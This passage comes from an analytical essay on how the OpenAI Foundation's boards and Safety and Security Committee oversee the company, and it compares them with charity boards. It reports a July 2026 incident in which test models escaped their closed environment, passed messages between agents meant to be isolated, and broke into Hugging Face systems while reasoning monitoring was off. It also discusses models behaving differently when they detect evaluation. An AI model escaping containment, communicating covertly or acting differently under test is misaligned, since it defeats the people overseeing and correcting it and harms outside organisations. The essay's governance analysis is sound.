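| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | Voting member |
| David Vélez | Founder and chief executive of Nubank, a digital bank | Voting member |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY, a financial services company | Voting member |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Non-voting observer |
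| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, government adviser on AI | Non-voting observer |

Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Christiano has joined it, and its members also include D'Angelo and Nakasone, who vote on the company's board. D'Angelo is the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 and soon reinstated him.

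The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only the Foundation, and Christiano was appointed seven weeks before the deadline. California's memorandum had called for "at least one current" director to take this role, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to it. Instead, a newcomer took it, and no sitting director gave up a seat on the company's board. The number of people on both boards rose from seven to nine, although their share of the Foundation's board fell from 88% to 82%.

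A company that wanted a quiet committee would be unlikely to choose Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The Foundation says he will take no part in the Center's model evaluations or in any matter there involving OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify from outside.

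OpenAI's announcements of new directors do not mention pay. Nonprofits have to report directors' pay on their federal tax returns, but the nonprofit's 2024 return covers a period before the restructuring, so it does not show what these eleven directors receive now.

### Business ties

Several directors have business interests that depend partly on OpenAI. The fullest list is in *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned assessment by critics who had asked California's attorney general in May 2026 to intervene. It draws on documents from *Musk v. Altman*, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo own shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company that has discussed selling power to OpenAI. Taylor's company, Sierra, is a business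 partner of OpenAI.

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that the two bankers who joined in July run companies that are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. It concluded that a majority of directors had ties to OpenAI's business that could affect their judgement. But Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board easily meets the independence condition if independence is defined narrowly.

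A business tie does not prove that a deal was bad for OpenAI, and Altman owns no shares in OpenAI itself. But OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot check whether directors with such ties recused themselves. D'Angelo's interest is the most relevant to oversight, because he owns part of a supplier that benefits when OpenAI grows and sits on the committee that can slow OpenAI down.

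### What the directors said in court

The best public evidence of what the committee does comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He also said the company had not resisted.

This is sworn testimony about decisions that changed, so it is stronger evidence than a survey in which a board calls itself active, but it comes from the person who leads the committee. Kolter's published remarks do not identify the models, the length of the delays or the reasons for them. Two delays would suggest a demanding committee if it had done five reviews, but one that seldom intervenes if it had done fifty. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that mattered little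 to the company.

Taylor was asked at the same trial whether the Foundation had staff working on AI safety research. He replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that does research and "ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as an overseer.

That may read too much into one answer. Taylor was asked about research, and a board can leave daily safety work to a company while still checking it, as in Fama and Jensen's distinction between managing and controlling. But he chairs both boards, and he left out the Foundation's most important power over safety. The Foundation's home page has a similar emphasis, centring on three grant programmes.

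### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs. In May they noticed that supposedly separate AI agents were communicating, but did not understand how serious this was. In late June employees linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI later acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning had not been running on these tests. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's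 case arguably the most serious.

OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. The company has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier failures or was involved in the decisions to continue testing. Syzov (2026) reported, in a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article about Christiano's appointment, that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

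Different failures could explain this silence. If nobody told the committee about the warning signs, the company's reporting failed and the directors had little chance to act. If the committee knew and the tests went on anyway, its own judgement was at fault. It may also have asked questions and received reassuring answers. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing when the committee first heard about the problem.

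The incident also shows a limit of the committee's best-known power, which is to halt a release. That power cannot prevent a model from causing harm during testing, before anyone has proposed to release it. The committee's remit covers the company's safety practices in developing models as well as deploying them, so it could have asked how the company contained its tests. Whether it did is not public.

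OpenAI's written safety rules were also out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release, dated from April 2025, before the attorneys general secured the committee's powers, so it did not mention them. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. Not For Private Gain objected that the framework was supposed to be ready before models became this dangerous.

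California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Grants, staff and the missing report

The Foundation's grant-making is growing much faster than any visible capacity for oversight. OpenAI's nonprofit reported $7.6 million in grants for 2024. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in areas such as curing diseases and helping society adapt to AI. He also named a chief financial officer, a director of operations and several heads of programmes.

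Not For Private Gain calls this pace slow. At the September valuation, $1 billion is about 0.5% of the Foundation's stake, whereas the law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% a year. However, the stake is shares in one company that is not yet publicly traded, and these are harder to turn into grants than a normal endowment.

Not For Private Gain's report found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to helping the committee, which is its more important finding for oversight. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing one of the world's most technically complicated companies. The Foundation also had no chief executive. It announced a search for an executive director in March 2026 and had not publicly named one by early December.

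The OpenAI Foundation's recruitment is consistent with this. In August it described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs, but the ones it named were in grant programmes and administration. In July it had advertised for a programme officer in AI model safety, a job in its grant-making programme on AI resilience.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the company has to lend the Foundation staff on request, and several of its engineers could be working for the committee without any public announcement. The contract that governs this help is not public. If the committee uses borrowed staff, it relies on people whose careers are at the company they are helping to check.

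Not For Private Gain also assessed all 20 commitments. It rated five as compliant and eight as "presumed compliant", usually because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule on safety, the duty to support the Foundation and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It considered one partly met and one uncertain, and the deadlines for the other two had not yet passed. The campaign opposed much of the restructuring, so it has an interest in finding faults, but it presumed compliance on eight commitments that it could not check.

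Christiano's appointment has since met one of the two commitments that had deadlines. The other was to publish a first report on the company's progress towards its mission, which Not For Private Gain expected by late October 2026. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published it. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but gives no date, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time, although more than a year has passed since the restructuring.

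In November OpenAI announced another kind of outside check. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. Their findings could be valuable to the committee if they reach it directly, because they would not come from the managers whose work the committee reviews.

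### OpenAI's case and its critics'

OpenAI says that sharing directors between the boards avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together. This is a reasonable argument, because a director who votes on the company's budget and strategy learns things that someone on a separate charity board might never hear, and can act on them directly. OpenAI also argues that its structure represents the mission more strongly than any other in the industry.

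Its critics think the same people cannot hold the company to account on the charity's behalf. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that it was never realistic to expect them to put the mission ahead of profit. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, wants an independent charity to control the nonprofit's assets. These critics cite Blue Cross of California as a precedent, according to the Los Angeles news organisation LAist. In the 1990s the nonprofit insurer moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary and ended up giving more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

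An independent charity would remove most of the conflict, but it might lose the power to halt a release if it held only ordinary shares in OpenAI. The critics' proposal would therefore need to give the new charity the Class N shares or something like them.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman". That is a journalist's judgement, and the public record can neither confirm nor refute it. Kolter's two delays are some evidence against it, but they concern a committee that Altman does not run. There is no comparable public example of the full board overruling him since his return.

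### How Anthropic's trust differs

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no parent charity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds special shares that let it elect some of Anthropic's directors, a power designed to grow until it covers a majority. OpenAI's Foundation appoints every director of its company and mostly appoints its own members. The trust does not own a large investment in Anthropic, so its trustees have no endowment to protect, and it has no committee with a contractual right to block a release. It also has no agreement like the one that lets California's attorney general supervise the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent.

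## Which documented weaknesses carry over to boards that control AI companies

Almost no surveyed charity board has done the job that the OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees do, so the percentages from those surveys are weak evidence about them. The causes researchers have proposed may still apply. If directors neglect a charity's results because they have jobs elsewhere, people who oversee an AI company alongside another job are under the same pressure.

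We can judge whether a weakness carries over by identifying the mechanism that causes it in charities, checking whether the conditions for that mechanism exist at the AI board, and looking for anything observed there that the mechanism would explain. The weakness carries over if the conditions hold and does not if they are missing. It carries over in a changed form if the same mechanism works through something different, such as investors instead of donors. If the facts needed to decide are secret, outsiders cannot tell.

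A verdict of "carries over" means that the board is exposed to the weakness, though it may not have given in to it. A director with little time is more likely to skim her papers, but she may still read every page. Because a board can resist a pressure, observations mostly affect how confident we can be in a verdict.

### Little time and one source of information

Charity directors check too little partly because they have little spare time. Directors of the OpenAI Foundation face the same constraint. Taylor, D'Angelo, Vélez and Vince each run another company, and Kolter heads a university department. In BoardSource's 2015 survey, charity chairs spent an average of 14.5 hours a month on board work. If a Safety and Security Committee of five gave that much each, it would have about 73 hours a month, less than half of what one full-time employee works.

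The committee also has far more to look at than a charity board. Before the Hugging Face break-in, roughly 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain. At ten seconds each, one person would need 194 hours to read them. It would make no sense for a director to try, so the committee sees this kind of work only through summaries. OpenAI does not publish how often the committee meets, and it may pay its directors to spend more time than a volunteer could. But paid charity boards were no more active in oversight than unpaid ones, so lack of time is a weakness that carries over.

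Dependence on management for information carries over too, and it is probably the most serious weakness on the list. The tutoring charity's chair can ask the schools for reading scores, but no outside body routinely holds the test results of an unreleased AI model. Kolter is entitled to whatever the company's directors receive about AI safety, but they get it mostly from the company's staff. Anthropic's board similarly receives company-prepared reports on its models' capabilities and safeguards.

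Some events at OpenAI fit this pattern. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that OpenAI released ChatGPT without first informing the board, according to California Insider. Zilis is close to Musk, who brought the lawsuit, and the release took place under an earlier board. The more recent Hugging Face incident is more troubling because for a week the managers themselves did not know that their models were responsible, so a committee that relied on them for information could not have learned it from them.

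Employees are the obvious alternative to management as a source of information. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that Balesni, one of the three, had discussed his work on keeping models' reasoning readable with board members as well as executives, so at least some directors were hearing from researchers directly. The three dispute the grounds for their dismissal and fear that it has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in the matter, but if they are right, the committee has lost some of the only information from inside the company that does not pass through management.

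### The chief executive and the choice of directors

Some of the conditions for executive dominance clearly hold. Altman votes on both of OpenAI's boards, and of the other directors on the board that dismissed him in 2023, only D'Angelo remains. Outsiders cannot tell whether the most important conditions hold, because they do not know who drafts the agenda, who decides which papers the directors see, or who suggested the newest members.

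The evidence is mixed. When OpenAI's earlier board dismissed Altman, it said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. The safety board was a staff body, separate from the nonprofit's directors, but the episode shows how much can depend on one person's account of what somebody else has approved.

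Altman's return within days, after staff objected to his dismissal, also shows that a board can have the legal power to dismiss an executive but be unable to use it. A charity's staff may object when the board replaces their director, but they rarely have a rich rival employer ready to hire them.

Most of the current directors joined after these events. Altman left the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, a move that Fortune (2025) said was seen as making the committee more independent, and the committee has since delayed models. So it is unclear whether Altman dominates the Foundation's board today. The board's minutes and the record of who nominated its last three directors would do much to settle the question.

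Whether the Foundation's board recruits through acquaintance is equally hard to judge. Charity boards that recruit friends tend to be less active, and the Foundation's board mostly chooses its own members, so it could easily do the same. Vélez and Vince run companies that are customers of OpenAI, and its leaders may have known them before inviting them. But customers aren't necessarily friends, and a search firm might have suggested the same two people. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, yet when he joined the board he was saying publicly that the industry was not managing its risks.

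### Capital instead of donations

A charity's need for gifts can crowd out oversight and make directors unwilling to upset donors. The Foundation doesn't need donors, because its stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion, but the company it controls does need money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and reportedly plans to sell shares to the public by 2027.

Investors in a business owned by a nonprofit typically get no board seat because that would look like a conflict of interest, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. At OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints directors, but some of its appointees run the company's commercial partners. In September, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Ogunlesi's investment firm, for example, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. D'Angelo's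 company, Quora, runs Poe, a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer.

A director with such a tie has much the same reason to keep quiet as a charity director who does not want to offend a donor. The Foundation's own wealth adds to the pressure, because a delay that lowers the company's value also lowers the value of the Foundation's stake, possibly by billions of dollars. Few museum trustees risk a loss that large by asking a question. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in their company, so the pressure on them should be weaker.

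*OpenAI Report Card* lists two official responses to the business ties, an investigation by the House Oversight Committee and a letter from ten state attorneys general to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales. The letter asked the commission to scrutinize Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public. The weakness carries over in a changed form, but these are inquiries, and no public evidence shows that a commercial tie has changed a decision about safety.

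### Two jobs, one of them visible

Many charity directors do not know what their job is, or think it pointless. Neither problem is likely at the Foundation, because the California memorandum sets out its duties in detail and its work is clearly important. The difficulty is that the public can see its board giving money away but not overseeing the company. When Fortune asked Kolter in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

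Outside criticism can also push the board towards grantmaking. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation in California, who called a $40.5 million round of grants "an embarrassingly small amount". The board can answer that complaint by giving more. It has no equally simple answer to other philanthropic leaders, who told the newspaper that early grants do little to resolve doubts about the Foundation's independence. Taylor's description of the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" fits a board whose attention is drifting towards grants. Confusion about purpose carries over in this changed form, and probably affects the full board more than the committee, which has only one job.

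### Paperwork, skills and candidates

Small charities often lack committees and written policies because they cannot afford them and nobody insists on them. This weakness does not carry over to OpenAI, which can afford them and had two attorneys general insisting on them, but it is common elsewhere in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the written safety rules of twelve AI developers. On oversight by a board committee, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored highest, with 90%. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approves the safety policy and receives reports but has no designated risk committee. The other nine scored 10% or less.

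A high score for a document is weak evidence of good conduct. OpenAI earned its 90% partly for a sentence promising that the committee "will be given visibility into processes". Larger charities had more written rules than small ones, but their directors reviewed one another's business deals less often.

OpenAI's newer documents give some cause for concern. In May 2026 it published a second set of safety rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. These rules mostly cover models that OpenAI releases, whereas its older Preparedness Framework also covers models it uses internally. Not For Private Gain calls the new rules a "watered-down version". The difference in coverage matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

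Lack of financial skill does not carry over either. Directors with no training in finance missed an unfunded pension plan at St. Clare's Hospital, but the Foundation's board includes the heads of two financial companies and the founder of an investment firm. If directors monitor what they already understand, as Miller found, this board should notice a cash shortage sooner than a badly designed safety test. The two directors whose main work is AI research, Kolter and Christiano, have no vote on the company's board.

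Most charities struggle to find directors. The OpenAI Foundation can presumably find plenty of distinguished people willing to serve, but candidates who understand advanced AI and have no financial interest in it are scarce, because many people with that knowledge work for AI companies or own shares in them. More than ten months passed before the Foundation appointed a second director who does not serve the company, and Christiano has to stay out of government work involving OpenAI. The difficulty appears to carry over in a changed form, but this is the least certain of the verdicts, because OpenAI may simply have left the appointment late.

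| Weakness in charities | Verdict for the OpenAI Foundation | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce time | Carries over | Published hours and meeting dates, or full-time staff for the committee |
| Dependence on management for information | Carries over | Regular reports to the committee from people the company does not employ |
| Executive dominance | Cannot be told | Minutes, and records of who sets the agenda |
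| Recruitment through acquaintance | Cannot be told | An account of how the board found its newest directors |
| Fundraising focus | Carries over as dependence on capital and commercial partners | Proof that directors with business ties stay out of related decisions |
| Confusion about purpose | Carries over as two competing jobs | A yearly public account of the board's oversight of the company |
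| Missing policies and committees | Does not carry over | Signs that the promised committees do not exist or rarely meet |
| Lack of financial skill | Does not carry over | The departure of the directors from finance |
| Difficulty in finding directors | Carries over as a shortage of independent experts | A list of qualified candidates whom the board turned down |

### The same people on both boards

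Researchers who surveyed charities usually asked about one board at a time. They had little reason to ask what happens when the same people sit on both a board and the one it is supposed to oversee, as nine of the Foundation's eleven directors do.

Suppose the company's board unanimously agrees to sell a large part of the business, which requires the Foundation's written approval. The nine shared directors then consider the same sale again as members of the Foundation's board. If Kolter and Christiano object, the sale still passes nine to two. Under a simple majority rule, it would fail only if at least four of the nine also reversed their votes. The Foundation's approval is supposed to provide a second opinion, but it will usually repeat the company board's decision.

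The committee is less lopsided. Fortune reported in November 2025 that Kolter's three colleagues on it all sat on the company's board. If that is still true, three of the committee's five members vote on that board now that Christiano has joined. The conflict is also smaller for safety decisions, because the company's directors are supposed to consider only the mission in making them. But a director who has approved a launch budget may later find it harder to believe that the launch is unsafe.

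Sharing directors prevents one known kind of failure. Few people sat on more than one of the Allegheny hospital system's boards, so none of the boards could see managers moving cash between hospitals. The nine shared directors at OpenAI could not easily claim that they didn't know what was happening elsewhere in the organization. But the arrangement that helps them find out about a problem also makes it harder for them to act on it as outsiders would.

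Before OpenAI's restructuring, the legal scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that if the nonprofit did not follow charity and tax law, the businesses beneath it could put profit ahead of its purpose. They urged some government authority to stay alert. One modest safeguard would be a lawyer whose only client is the Foundation, to advise its directors when its interests differ from the company's. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say whether the Foundation's board already has one.

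### When the subject moves faster than the meetings

A charity's programme rarely changes much between board meetings, but the situation at OpenAI changed within days in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and by 7 July the company had patched it and resumed its tests. If such events can happen on any day, a committee that meets every two months has about a 5% chance of meeting within those three days. The chance rises to about 39% for the 24 days between 27 June, when responders linked suspicious activity to the test, and OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July.

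A meeting would almost certainly have fallen between 12 May, when the agents began using their message board, and the disclosure. But meeting more often would not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff did not at first understand the messages.

AI development may speed up. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and his own guess ranges from several months to several years. He thinks algorithms could improve more in the six months after that than they have since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. A board that met every two months would meet three times in that half-year. Christiano calls his forecast extremely uncertain, and he could be wrong by years.

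OpenAI's written rules have already fallen behind its models. The company had said it would update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "critical" level of risk. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach this level in cybersecurity. It had not yet updated the framework, which set out no safeguards for such models. An accountant on a charity's board can rely on much of what she learned twenty years ago, but a director whose knowledge of AI is two years old may not recognise a risk when reading about it.

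A committee can partly solve this by deciding in advance which events must be reported to it immediately. It could rule that if a model gains unauthorised access to the internet, the test stops until two members have reviewed the incident. Like the written limits in Carver's model, such a rule works only for dangers that somebody has foreseen. This one would have covered the agents' internet access but might have missed their message board.

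### A safety report on Thursday, a vote on Tuesday

Judging by the dates in Syzov, OpenAI announced Astra's critical rating on 1 September and released the model the same week. Syzov also reports that the committee has the final say on releases. The committee may have been reviewing drafts since early August, when OpenAI first said that Astra might reach the critical level. What it saw, and when, is not public, so this section uses an invented case instead.

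Suppose a committee of five part-time directors receives a 150-page safety report on a Thursday. The company's staff wrote it, the committee has to vote on Tuesday, and the launch is planned for the next day. According to the report, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems, but new safeguards contain the risk. In 500 test runs, the model never tried to escape its closed environment.

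If each of the five members can spare six hours, the committee has thirty hours, which is enough to read the report but not to check a single test. Two members are AI researchers, so the other three will probably leave the technical chapters to them. Each researcher may assume that the other has examined the escape tests most closely. This is the volunteer's dilemma again, and here checking takes everyone a lot of work.

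The committee also knows only about the 500 runs the company chose to do. Suppose the model would try to escape once in every thousand runs. The chance of seeing no attempt in 500 runs is 0.999^500, or about 61%. The committee would therefore probably see a clean result even from a model that would make thousands of attempts over millions of uses. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a thousand, the company would need about 3,000 runs without an attempt. A director doesn't need to know about AI to ask how many runs there were and how many would have been enough.

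More test runs cannot solve every problem, because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects how they behave. A director from outside the field probably wouldn't think of this, and the report might not mention it.

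The launch date also adds pressure. Three of the five members may sit on the board that approved the schedule, and customers are expecting the model on Wednesday. If the committee asks for two more weeks, everyone will see the harm from the delay, but nobody will see a benefit if the model was safe all along. All of this can happen without a domineering chief executive or a dishonest report. The report's writers may sincerely believe that the safeguards work.

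The committee does have one advantage that charity boards seldom have, a right of approval. The company should not release the model until the committee agrees, so the members don't have to decide by Tuesday. They could send back four questions and wait for the answers. Kolter has testified that the committee's requests for more data have delayed models in this way.

Two full-time staff would give the committee about 320 extra hours a month, more than four times what its members are likely to have. The staff could follow the tests for months before the report arrived, ask for 3,000 runs while there was still time to do them, and tell the members on Thursday which ten pages mattered. This would relieve the shortage of time and much of the shortage of skill, but not the problems caused by the launch date or the shared directors. The members might also stop reading the reports themselves, as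 directors sometimes stop reading the accounts once they have a good treasurer. The staff would need to work for the committee permanently, because engineers on loan from the company would be assessing colleagues they expected to return to.

Outside assessors would change who produces the evidence. OpenAI's agreements with four research organisations give some idea of how this might work. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewards models for undermining human control and whether anyone would detect it. METR can set its own priorities within one large training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, which is close to what the committee in this example lacks.

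The conditions on an evaluator's access matter as much as the access itself. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. A committee entitled to the company's confidential material could ask to see the passages withheld from the public.

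Outside evaluators' access has already caused a dispute. Altman had promised them "employee level" access, but safety researchers told NPR (2026) that the programme falls far short of that promise. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, the company under assessment has a large say in what the assessors examine, much as the tutoring charity's executive director might choose which schools send in their scores.

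Apollo's findings could also arrive too late for a particular vote. Four months from the mid-November announcement is mid-March, after the committee would have voted on a model it had to approve in December. The committee would gain most if it chose the assessors' questions itself and refused to vote until it had their answers.

### Are small charities the wrong comparison?

The most obvious objection to applying these surveys to boards that control AI companies is that most of the charities surveyed were tiny beside OpenAI. Ostrower found that 32% of boards were very active in monitoring programmes, but it would be a mistake to conclude from that figure that the OpenAI Foundation's board probably is not.

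The carry-over test uses none of those percentages. It depends on what causes each weakness, and two of the nine fail it because they arise from being small or poor. The two that carry over unchanged, scarce time and dependence on management, also appear at large organisations with distinguished boards, including Allegheny, Pennsylvania State University and the companies whose directors PwC surveys. If a weakness appears in charities, hospitals and companies alike, it matters less which of them we compare the Foundation with. The verdicts on fundraising and recruitment rely much more on evidence from charities, so they are less secure.

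The objection is right that a list of weaknesses taken from charity research will leave out any that charities do not have. Shared directors and a fast-moving subject are two examples, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. Scholars have not filled this gap, since the academic work on OpenAI as a nonprofit has come mainly from lawyers. In *Musk v. Altman*, a nonprofit-governance scholar named Schizer testified as a paid expert on directors' independence and relations between boards and chief executives, according to Piedmont Exedra. He described the customary practice of nonprofits, not how often their boards follow it. No published study yet seems to test the survey researchers' explanations on OpenAI's board.

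### Unusual powers and unusual scrutiny

A defender of the Foundation could also say that its board is nothing like a weak charity board, because it can halt a product, dismiss a company's directors and demand information, and because attorneys general, journalists and Congress are watching it. No charity in the surveys had comparable powers or scrutiny.

A board's powers help it most in acting on its judgements and less in getting reliable information. The committee could have stopped the July tests, but only if somebody had told it the tests were dangerous. The 2023 board used its power to dismiss Altman, but he was back within days.

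Outside scrutiny deserves more credit, since in the July incident Hugging Face found what OpenAI's managers had missed. But such scrutiny mostly begins after the damage, and outsiders can learn little when a board's proceedings are secret. The public learned about the committee's two formal delays only because a co-founder had sued the company and Kolter had to testify under oath.

### What two delays are worth

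Those delays are evidence that the committee is not a pure rubber stamp, since on at least two occasions its scrutiny changed a model's release date.

How much the two delays count as evidence depends on how many releases the committee has reviewed, which OpenAI has not published. Suppose a demanding committee would formally delay one release in five, and a weak one would delay one in fifty. If the committee has reviewed ten releases, two delays are about 20 times as likely from the demanding committee as from the weak one. If it has reviewed fifty, they are about 170 times as likely from the weak one. At around 25 reviews, they are about equally likely from either.

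Kolter also described other delays caused by requests for more data. Counting them would strengthen the case that the committee is demanding, perhaps by a lot, but he did not say how many there were. Knowing what happened during the delays would help even more. The committee made the model safer if the company added a safeguard because of something a member had noticed, but it changed only the release date if the company used the time to finish work it had already planned.

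Even a demanding committee can depend on management for information. The members in the invented case could delay every release by a month without learning that 500 runs were too few. To find that out, they need someone who can tell them what the company's report leaves out.
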